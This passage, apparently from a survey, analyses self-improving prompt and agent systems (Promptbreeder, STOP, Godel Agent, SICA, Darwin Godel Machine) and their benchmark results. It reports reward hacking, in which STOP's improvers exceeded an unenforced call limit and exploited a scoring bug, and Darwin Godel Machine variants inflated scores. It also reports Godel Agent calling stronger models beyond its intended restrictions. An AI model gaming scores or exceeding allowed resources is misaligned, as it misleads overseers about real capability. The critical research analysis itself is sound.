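The first version of *Promptbreeder*, from 2023, includes another test, this one on ETHOS with the vague problem description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. It scored 68.7% without hyper-mutation or the varied starting prompts of both kinds. Restoring the mutation of mutation-prompts during the run raised this to 70.4%, and adding the varied starting mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. Here too, changing the mutation-prompts during the search helped a little, but less than the variety the researchers put in at the start.

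The first version also contrasts Promptbreeder with APE by stating that fitness keeps increasing throughout the run, a claim missing from the corresponding passage in the ICML version. In both versions, Fernando and colleagues say they ran their arithmetic experiments until training fitness appeared to plateau, typically after 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations. Promptbreeder therefore kept improving for longer than APE's three rounds, but it did level off. The plateau alone doesn't show whether the mutation-prompts had stopped getting better or the model had reached the best score that any prompt could get from it.

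H stays the same throughout, so nothing can improve the way the search rewrites mutation-prompts. Adding a prompt to rewrite H would only move the fixed instruction up one level. EURISKO avoided this regress by letting heuristics modify one another, but that was also how H59 came to exploit the system. Fernando and colleagues also point out that Promptbreeder produces new ways of generating prompts but no new ways of evaluating them.

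### Prompt evolution since Promptbreeder

Later research confirms that the wording of a mutation instruction matters. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid version so that selection played no part. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction. The model produced fewer than 10 different programs before repeating itself with one wording, and more than 250 with another. An older operator that replaces random pieces of code produced about 270.

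The difference held up when Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the wordings 30 times each. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 different programs with 140 different structures. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 52 programs, with fewer than two structures on average. Wordings that seemed to mean the same thing often gave very different results. People are evidently bad at predicting which mutation-prompts will work, which is a good argument for searching over them. But Gurkan and colleagues measured variety, and a varied set of programs need not contain any better ones.

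Their results also suggest two limits on what hyper-mutation can achieve. First, applying H repeatedly to a mutation-prompt is itself a form of repeated rewriting, so the mutation-prompts may end up cycling through a few variants. Fernando and colleagues observed that a model's output tended to drift off or get stuck when they fed it back in without other context. Second, the model is frozen, and a better mutation-prompt may not make up for a model that tends to repeat itself. Gurkan and colleagues compared seven models on four wordings, and the models ranked in largely the same order with each. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301. The exact ranking is uncertain because they ran each combination only once.

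Later comparisons with "Promptbreeder" do not always test hyper-mutation, its most distinctive feature. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) uses the name for a mutation step that picks at random from three fixed instructions: make the prompt clearer, make its reasoning steps more explicit, or make it more concise. A poor result for this version would be little evidence about whether hyper-mutation works.

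Some recent systems instead give the model better information for rewriting prompts. Promptbreeder gave its model little information about why a task-prompt had failed. It even left out the scores of the prompts in its lists, because early experiments suggested that the model did not understand them. *GEPA* (2025) has the model reflect in words on the results of trial runs and draw general rules from them. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights, by an average of 6% with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimizer, by more than 10%. *LEVI* (2026) uses a detailed template that tells the model to write examples and explicit rules into the new prompt, because the assistant that uses the prompt will not see the feedback. The template stays the same, but the feedback changes, so later rewrites can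 still be better informed than early ones.

### EvoX: evolving the search strategy

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) changes a different part of the process that produces variation, the search strategy. This strategy determines which earlier solution the model will modify, which other solutions it will see for inspiration, and whether it should refine the chosen solution, restructure it or change it freely. A language model writes instructions for these three kinds of change at the start of each problem, and the search then evolves the strategy for choosing among them.

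EvoX gives each strategy a score of its own, whereas a mutation-prompt in Promptbreeder has none. It uses a strategy for a window of W evaluations, normally a tenth of the total, and compares the best solution before and after:

J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W

Here s_start and s_end are the best scores at the beginning and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, where progress is usually harder. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, a language model writes a new strategy based on a successful earlier one and a summary of the current population. The solutions found so far carry over.

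This signal is more direct than Promptbreeder's and covers several evaluations instead of one child, but it still depends on the strategy's timing as well as its quality. A strategy that takes over just before a breakthrough can get credit for work that earlier strategies did, and a good one can score badly if little room for improvement is left when it starts. EvoX stores a description of the population with each score so the model can account for these circumstances.

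On a signal-processing problem, a fixed strategy of random choices improved the score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled. EvoX started with the same strategy and finished 34.1% higher after 100 evaluations. Its main gains were 0.119, 0.056 and 0.022, in that order. On a geometry problem, Liu and colleagues ran four fixed strategies, which all levelled off early. EvoX got further from each of the same four starting points. It also beat other evolutionary systems on most of the nearly 200 problems tested.

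These comparisons are good evidence that changing the strategy during a run is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the later strategies are better. In the signal-processing run, EvoX moved from random choices to refining the best solution, then to combining solutions with different strengths, then to large structural changes, and finally to small adjustments. Small adjustments suited the end of the run, but refining the best solution had failed around iteration 20. The useful strategy depended on the stage of the search, as the best step size does in an evolution strategy.

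A search can keep adjusting in this way without becoming a better improver. To show that EvoX had become one, Liu and colleagues would need a swap test between an early and a late version. The late version would have a longer record of past strategies to learn from, which could help. Both versions would use the same model to write strategies and the same formula for J.

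## STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA: programs that rewrite themselves along one line of descent

Promptbreeder rewrites its mutation-prompts with an instruction that never changes. In STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA, released between 2023 and 2025, the program that makes the changes can also rewrite its own code, though the language model stays frozen. Each of these systems has only one editor at a time, which produces the next version, whereas Promptbreeder keeps a population in competition. If the editor makes a bad change to itself, there may be no other editor to replace it.

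### STOP: scoring an improver by the programs it improves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with an "improver", a program that takes another program and tries to return a better one. It receives a utility function u, which scores programs, a starting program s and a language model L:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver can run the utility function on any candidate and give the model a written description of the function. The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best one.

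An improver is a program too, so another improver can work on it, as long as there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use a "meta-utility", û:

û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

To calculate this, the system runs the improver on the starting program for each task and scores the programs that it returns. STOP then applies each improver to its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

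In the first round, the handwritten improver I₀ receives its own source code as the program to improve, with û as the utility function. It prompts the model for better versions of that code. The system tries each proposed improver on the tasks, and I₀ returns the one whose programs score best. That improver becomes I₁, which rewrites its own code in the next round. If I₁ searches better than I₀, it can use that advantage to find I₂.

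The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves ordinary programs, but the recursion depends on how well it improves other improvers. Zelikman and colleagues treat the first ability as a rough guide to the second. Defining the second directly seems circular, because an improver's score would depend on the scores of the improvers it produces.

An appendix to the paper shows how to avoid this problem for a close variant of the improver. With probability λ, the system scores an improver on ordinary tasks. Otherwise the improver first produces a successor, and the system scores the successor by the same rule. If λ is one half, the improver's own results get half the weight, its successor's get a quarter, the next successor's get an eighth, and so on. The experiments used the simpler meta-utility. The recursive score would need far more computation, since producing each successor requires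 another search.

### What happened over several rounds

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule labels each ten-bit string by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few with the wrong label, and has to label 20 new ones. Guessing gets about half of them right.

With GPT-4, the handwritten improver produced programs that were about 61% accurate. Average accuracy across five runs rose over three rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues caution that a single run may not improve in every round, partly because an improver that is better at improving programs for the puzzle may be worse at improving its own code.

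Three rounds are too few to show whether returns compounded, but the changes suggest that they did not. GPT-4 proposed whole search methods, such as keeping the best few candidates and extending each, but Zelikman and colleagues observed that later rewrites tended to be smaller and less creative, often adding a cache or a temperature schedule to an existing method. In one run of ten rounds, however, the improver began to alternate between exploring new solutions and refining good ones only at the seventh rewrite, and the eighth added a counter to determine which was working better.

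With weaker models, the average score fell. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was wrong or too crude. Performance fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation. GPT-3.5 had started ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, because GPT-4 often wrote complicated programs that ran out of time. The initial score was a poor predictor of which model could improve its own scaffold.

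These models are now outdated, but there is newer evidence that model strength matters. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This beat more structured methods when the model was strong, but lost to them when it was of medium strength.

### Transfer to new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers, the product of four rounds on the parity puzzle, and tried it on five tasks it had never worked on. The handwritten improver and the evolved one began with the same program for each task:

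| Task | Starting program | After handwritten improver | After evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

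This is close to a swap test. The evolved improver did better on all five tasks, so the search had found a method that worked beyond the puzzle it trained on. Gains of this size on unfamiliar problems are the best evidence from any of the three systems that a late improver was better than an early one.

The comparison was not quite even, though, because the evolved improver requests three batches of candidates from the model at different temperatures, while the handwritten one requests a single batch. Some of the advantage may come from making more attempts. On the parity puzzle, a plain handwritten program that used every permitted model call scored 64.2%, about three points above the first improver. *Dalek* (2026) cites a later comparison by Wang and colleagues with matched budgets, in which automatically evolving the scaffold did not consistently beat using more computation on each task.

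The transfer test also does not show whether the evolved improver was better at rewriting improvers. Testing that would require giving both improvers the same third improver to rewrite and scoring the two results.

The meta-utility also rewarded cheating. Zelikman and colleagues stated a limit on model calls but did not strictly enforce it. Most of the first programs stayed within it, but those that exceeded it scored better, so selection favored them. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. As with EURISKO's H59, selection did not separate real improvements from ways around the scoring.

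### Gödel Agent: replacing code while it runs

STOP has a fixed outer loop that starts each round and gives the improver its own code. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put this loop inside the agent, where the agent can change it. Their agent has a solver, π, which answers questions, and a learning routine, I, which changes the agent. The routine produces new versions of both:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

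Here rₜ is the solver's latest score and g is the goal, which the agent receives as a prompt.

The agent makes these changes by "monkey patching", which means replacing part of a program while it runs. Python keeps functions in memory under their names and looks up the name at each call. If the agent stores new code under the name "solver", the next call to the solver runs that code without a restart. The agent can replace the functions of its learning routine in the same way.

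The model chooses the order of its actions, but a typical cycle goes as follows:

1. The agent reads its own code from memory, including the learning routine.
2. The routine sends the code, the latest score and the goal to the model, which replies with a list of actions.
3. The agent carries out an update. For example, it may install a new solver that generates five answers to each question and picks the most common one.
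4. It runs the new solver on a set of validation questions and records the score.
5. The routine calls itself to begin another cycle, using whatever code is now in memory.

In step 3, the update can also change the learning routine itself. In one experiment, the agent added more detailed analysis of error messages and a way to run optimizations in parallel. Step 5 then starts the rewritten routine, which makes the next change and may rewrite itself again. If an action causes an error, the agent skips the remaining actions on its list and carries the error message into the next cycle.

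Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the changes and the weaker GPT-3.5 to run the finished solvers. They ran six searches on each of four benchmarks, with at most 30 cycles per search. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM tests mathematics in several languages, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The scores below are percentages on separate test questions:

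| System | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, the starting solver | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of seven hand-designed agents | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent without restrictions | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search, which uses ADAS's fixed meta agent, by almost 11 points on MGSM. Its leads on MMLU and GPQA were well within the margins of error, about three points on each score. Yin and colleagues estimate that a full Gödel Agent search cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

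It is unclear how much of this came from letting the learning routine change. Yin and colleagues did not test a version of Gödel Agent with a frozen routine, and they took the competing systems' scores from the earlier ADAS paper. Their goal prompt also recommends specific techniques, including debate between models and assigning roles, so the search began with ideas already used by hand-designed agents in the comparison.

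The scores in the last row are much higher because the agent, without restrictions, sometimes called stronger models such as GPT-4o for help with the questions. This made it better at answering them, but doesn't show whether it had become better at improving itself.

Yin and colleagues also removed the agent's initial tools one at a time and repeated the MGSM search. The score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling and to 50.8% without a tool for analyzing the situation before acting. It fell less, to 57.1% without the tool for running code and to 60.4% without the tool for calling a language model, because the agent could write its own replacements for these.

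Many of the agent's changes temporarily lowered its score. This happened in 92 of 100 searches on MGSM, and 14 searches ended with a worse solver than they began with. One solver from an MGSM run guessed the operation from keywords, so it added up all the numbers when a question contained the word "total". The agent usually recovered from such mistakes, because it could tell from the low score that something was wrong and its learning routine still worked.

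Yin and colleagues examined the search more closely on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve a prompt, the agent wrote an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle. When they compared starting methods, searches that began with better ones converged faster and improved less. They report that the agent reached its performance limit without getting better at optimizing. Searches that began with weaker methods made more changes but never overtook Tree of Thoughts, the strongest starting method. This looks more like a search stalling near a ceiling than one whose gains compound.

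### SICA: the best coder edits the next version

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied self-editing to SICA, a full coding agent that could already edit files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents. The system tests each new version on a set of benchmarks and stores its code and results. The best version so far then reads these records, chooses an improvement and implements it in the codebase.

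"Best" refers to a utility score that combines accuracy, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, times above 300 seconds count as 300, and the system halves U if the agent runs out of time. Saving 30 seconds or one dollar per problem raises U as much as solving an extra 5% of the problems.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a cost of about $7,000. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, its accuracy rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% in round 8, reached 47% in round 9 and was back at 27% in round 13. It then jumped to 53% and ended at 51%. With only 50 problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so some of this movement is probably noise. On LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive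 programming, accuracy rose only from 65% to 71%.

Much of the early gain came from faster file editing. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and a five-minute time limit held down its score. SICA soon wrote itself tools that edit part of a file. These tools should also help the agent with its next self-edit, so gains could compound. But Robeyns and colleagues did not measure whether later versions were better at editing the agent, and gains on SWE-bench Verified did not accelerate. The record rose by 5 points in round 3, 16 in round 4, 9 in round 9 and 6 in round 14.

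SICA gained little on tasks where the underlying model was already strong. On its own, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 87% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 79% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. SICA's starting agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged only 76% across the two and improved little in further rounds. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning steps in the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning.

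Later systems have scored well above SICA on coding. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a 2026 result of 78.3% on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. That system used a newer model, so the difference does not measure how much the search method has improved.

### What each system selects on

The three systems differ in how closely their scores are tied to the ability to improve things:

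| System | What the score measures | How the next editor is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The programs that an improver produces | The current improver returns its highest-scoring proposal |
| Gödel Agent | The solver's answers | The model decides whether to keep, revise or undo a change |
| SICA | Coding accuracy, cost and speed | The version with the highest utility so far takes over |

Gödel Agent's score is the least direct. A rewrite of the learning routine doesn't change the solver, so the score right afterward is the same whether the rewrite was good or bad. A better routine can raise the score only through later changes to the solver. By then other things have changed too, and the model has to judge which change caused the improvement.

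SICA, like the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, uses coding tasks as a stand-in for self-editing. This is reasonable for a file-editing tool, which the agent uses in both kinds of work. But self-editing also requires choosing well what to change, and in a benchmark problem that choice is already made. Robeyns and colleagues report that one of their main difficulties was getting the agent to think of new and feasible modifications. A version could therefore rank highest because it solves given problems quickly, even if it has poor ideas for improving an agent.

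STOP avoids this substitution, but it has to run every proposed improver on several tasks, and each run involves its own search. One round on the small parity puzzle took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4. Doing the same with software problems that take minutes each would require far more time and computation.

### When a change damages the editor

A bad change to the solver usually lowers its score, and the editor can then repair it. A bad change to the editor is more serious because it damages the part that would make the repair. Four of the 100 Gödel Agent searches on MGSM ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had altered its learning routine so that it could make no further changes. If this risk stayed constant, about a third of searches ten times as long would end this way.

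An editor can also get worse without crashing. Some of the improvers that GPT-3.5 wrote for STOP replaced random pieces of text in a program, with a low probability for each line. A short puzzle program often survived this intact, but the improver's own code was longer and more likely to break. Such an improver could get an acceptable meta-utility and then ruin itself in the next round. In other runs, most proposals were harmful, so selection favored improvers that accidentally returned the original program unchanged, which stopped the search.

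STOP has little protection against such failures, because its outer loop installs whatever the current improver returns, without comparing it with the previous version. Some evolved improvers keep the original program among their candidates, so they can return it if they find nothing better. The one in the transfer test picks only from the new candidates, even if all of them are worse. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a change for the worse can lead to further deterioration. A worse improver makes worse changes to itself, so the feedback that could compound gains can also compound losses.

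Unlike a Gödel machine, systems that rely on testing cannot rule out harmful changes in advance, so they need some way to recover. One way is to prevent the program from editing part of its code, as Lenat did with EURISKO. Another is to make changes reversible. *EvoUndo* (2026) allows a self-edit only if the system can recover from it. The saved copy and the code that restores it must be stored where the agent cannot overwrite them, or a bad edit could disable them.

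SICA's rule for choosing the editor also keeps bad versions from editing the agent. Version 13 solved far fewer SWE-bench problems than version 12, and was slower and more expensive, so it would not have become the editor. An earlier version produced version 14, which set the record. The rule works less well when a version gets a high score by luck, because that version remains the editor until another one beats its score.

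It also doesn't prevent the search from getting stuck on one idea. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's first suggestions strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. In some runs, an early fixation on something minor, such as caching open files, lowered the quality of later suggestions. SICA keeps all its old versions, but only the top scorer can make edits, so a lower-scoring version with a more promising design has no descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, can also choose parents from the lower-scoring agents in its archive.

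## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents that edit their own code

Zhang and colleagues let lower-scoring agents become parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine to preserve "stepping stones", agents that are not the best so far but have a feature later agents can build on.

The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and an editor that can view, create or overwrite whole files but cannot change part of one. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which SICA also used, has Python tasks that often require changes to several files. Polyglot has exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises require writing a single-file solution from scratch. The agents always used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to edit themselves. They also used it to solve the SWE-bench tasks, but used OpenAI's o3-mini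 for the Polyglot tasks.

### One iteration

Each iteration produces one new agent, and begins with the choice of a parent. Every agent i in the archive has a score αᵢ, the share of benchmark tasks it solves, and a number nᵢ of children that can still edit code. The outer loop combines them into a weight:

wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

It picks agent i with probability pᵢ = wᵢ / (the sum of all the weights). The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second factor halves an agent's weight after its first working child and cuts it to a third after its second. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, but all the others have some chance. With an invented archive of four agents, the formula gives these results:

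| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 31% |
| C | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 35% |
| D | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 32% |

SICA would always choose D. Here, B is almost as likely to be chosen, because it has no children yet.

The formula ignores how good an agent's children are. Each working child makes an agent less likely to be a parent again, but children that break don't reduce its weight. Selection favors the ability to produce good children only indirectly, when those children get high scores and become parents themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine later replaced this rule with one based on how well an agent's descendants perform.

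Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes a change to the parent. The paper's main text describes the parent as analyzing its own logs and proposing a feature, but an appendix explains that o1 does this, because Zhang and colleagues found that it reasoned better than the other models available. The o1 model receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the attempted solution and the test results. It proposes one improvement that isn't specific to that task and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the format programmers use to report bugs and request features.

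The record also includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agents never see while solving tasks. In principle, o1's output could include hints that let the next agent hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

The parent then works on the issue as it would on any other coding task, but edits its own code. The result is the child, which the outer loop tests in stages to save money. It first gives the child 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code at all. On SWE-bench, children that pass get 50 more tasks. Those that solve over 40% of the 60 and rank among the top two in the archive get another 140. On Polyglot, a child has to solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to get the next 50.

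A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The outer loop discards the rest.

### What the agents can edit

Zhang and colleagues keep the agent's program and the outer loop in separate files of the released code. The division is as follows:

| Agents can edit | Agents cannot edit |
|---|---|
| The main program, including the steps it follows on each task | The archive and the rule for picking parents |
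| The tools, such as the file editor | The o1 model's role in choosing changes, and its prompt |
| The prompts they use when solving tasks | The benchmark tasks and the scoring |
| The code that manages the conversation with the model | The weights of the models |

Zhang and colleagues kept the outer loop fixed to limit computation. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Comparing two rules for picking parents would take at least one run with each, and they estimate that evolving the rule could require exponentially more computation.

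The fixed role of o1 is a more serious limit on self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction-writing step as a bottleneck. The o1 model decides what to change, and the evolving agent only carries it out. A better coder may implement o1's ideas more reliably, but o1 doesn't get better at coming up with them. Its proposals can improve only because it is working from a different agent's code and failures.

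There is evidence that this step matters a great deal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that each edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine is based on one failed attempt at one task, which may reflect that task more than any general weakness. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Its score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. A similar search that used only single failures reached 77.9% with the same model and the same number of evaluations and edits. They ran few repeats, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

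### The assumption behind the self-reference

The system's key assumption is that a higher-scoring agent is also better at editing agents, including itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, goes further and treats better benchmark results as proof that the system has become better at improving itself.

Using o1 makes the assumption more plausible than it was for SICA. SICA had to think of its own modifications, which no benchmark problem requires. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent receives a written issue about a Python codebase, much like a SWE-bench task. The assumption therefore covers only the ability to carry out a change, not the ability to choose a good one.

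The assumption could still fail in several ways. A new feature might help with the benchmark but not with self-editing. For example, the best agent from the Polyglot run had code for interpreting the test output of Rust and JavaScript programs, which doesn't help with editing an agent written in Python. Sakana AI also reports that some variants raised their measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

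A further problem on Polyglot is that the agents solved tasks with o3-mini but edited themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agent raised o3-mini's score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same agent scored 33.3% and the starting agent scored 32.0%, a difference of about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise. The best agent was therefore hardly a better coder than the starting agent when it used the model that did the editing, so its higher score with o3-mini is poor evidence that it had become a better editor.

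The underlying model could also be good at coding but bad at working out why an agent fails. Liu and colleagues warn that a specialist model that codes better but is weaker at general reasoning may improve itself less. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids this problem by using o1 to diagnose failures.

The assumption has little support outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Getting better at poetry would not necessarily make it better at modifying its own code.

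### Results after 80 iterations

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. A version of OpenHands, the strongest open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. Some shrinkage is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system three times on Polyglot, and the scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result was fairly repeatable.

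These scores are now far out of date. The open model that Liu and colleagues used in 2026 scored 68.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks before any evolution, which is about the same as, or well above, what the Darwin Gödel Machine scored on SWE-bench after its whole run.

### The best agent's lineage

Six modifications separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting one. In order, they gave the agent the ability to:

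1. check that its solution changes at least one file other than the tests, and try again if it doesn't
2. view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file
3. replace an exact piece of text in a file, as long as that text occurs only once, instead of overwriting the file
4. summarize the earlier conversation when it gets too long for the model
5. write up to three solutions, run the project's existing tests on each, and have a model help pick the best
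6. show its earlier solutions and their test results to the model when making a new attempt, and ask the model to choose only when the best test scores are tied.

Like SICA's new editing tools, the second, third and fourth changes should also help with the next self-edit.

The other three changes mostly give the agent more attempts at a task. This can raise the score without improving any single attempt, and it takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent. They do not report how well the starting agent would do with the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain came from extra computation.

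The third change also shows how much the details of an edit can matter. Agents 6 and 24 in the archive were both attempts to make the file editor more precise. Agent 6 kept the command that overwrites files and added optional ways to edit by line or by piece of text, along with a safety check that rejected edits that changed the beginning or end of a file too much. It scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the overwriting command with the exact text replacement described above, and scored 40.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because agent 24's parent could already view selected lines, while agent 6 built on the original editor. But if the search had stopped producing changes to the editor after agent 6, it would have missed the feature that many later agents built on.

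Two agents on the path to the best one, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that builds only on its top scorer would have abandoned both. Sakana AI says that lower-scoring ancestors like these were instrumental in later breakthroughs. They may have been like the programs in experiments by Clune and colleagues that had to become less fit before they could reach a higher fitness. But a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so a child could also have scored lower than its parent by chance. The archive is useful in either case because it keeps lower-scoring agents.

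The best Polyglot agent developed many of the same features, including viewing selected lines, replacing exact text and making up to three attempts with feedback from tests. This suggests that the starting agent had a few obvious weaknesses that the models could already fix. Such a search could progress quickly at first and then slow down as the obvious fixes ran out.

### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

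Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evolved agents were still better than the starting agent under new conditions, with no further evolution:

| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
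| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did much better than the starting agent in all three tests. On Polyglot, it came close to the agent that had evolved on that benchmark, which scored 30.7%. It did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved with, so its tools and workflow were not just fixes for one model's quirks.

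The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. All three of its gains are small enough to be noise, though Zhang and colleagues also count them as evidence of generality. Its changes may have mainly helped with problems that o3-mini had but the Claude models did not.

In another experiment, the researchers evolved an agent using only the Python tasks in Polyglot and then tested it on the other languages. Compared with the agent evolved on all the languages, it did slightly better on Python and worse on the rest. It still did far better on the other languages than either the starting agent or Aider, a popular coding agent developed by hand.

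All of these tests measure how well the evolved agents solve tasks, not how well they improve other agents.

### What remains without self-editing or the archive

To find out what each part of the system contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed. The last column gives the share of new agents that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children |
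|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Top scorer always chosen as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

In the version with a fixed meta agent, the starting agent makes every edit. The archive, the rule for picking parents and the instruction-writing step stay the same. If the outer loop picks agent 24 as a parent, for example, the starting agent edits agent 24's code, whereas in the full system agent 24 would edit its own code. Comparing the two versions therefore isolates the benefit of having the evolved agents do the editing.

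The full system's score rose by 30 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. Without self-editing, it still rose by 19 and 14 points. About 60% of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search, in which fixed models suggested and wrote new features and the archive kept the agents that worked. Self-editing added the rest, about 10 points on each benchmark.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system. A gap of 10 points is large compared with the 2.3-point spread of those runs, but results for the other versions may vary more. Each version also had the same number of iterations rather than the same budget. The run with a fixed meta agent cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system, so it could have run much longer for the same money.

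The share of new agents that could still edit code is the most direct sign that the evolved agents were better editors. In the full system, about 41 of 80 could, compared with 26 when the starting agent did all the editing. But this measures only whether an edit left the new agent working, not whether it improved the agent. The extra working agents also gave the full system more to choose from, which would tend to raise its best score even if the average working agent was no better.

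The version without an archive always edits the most recent working agent, however low its score, so a bad change becomes the starting point for all later agents. It gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, even though its agents edited themselves. Its share of working children was no higher than with the fixed meta agent. This is consistent with the key assumption that better coders are better editors, since its agents hardly improved at coding.

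A version that always chose the top scorer as the parent, as SICA does, avoided most of this damage and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Much of the archive's value therefore comes from being able to return to the best agent so far. Letting lower scorers become parents too added another 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, about as much as self-editing did.

### Whether the gap widened

Zhang and colleagues report that the version with a fixed meta agent improved in the early iterations but that its gains quickly tapered off, while the full system kept finding better agents. The gap between them therefore widened over the run, as we would expect if self-editing produced compounding returns.

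However, the gap could widen even if neither editor got better. If both versions had gained points at constant rates, with the full system's rate somewhat higher, a gap of 11 points after 80 iterations would have been about 3 points after 20.

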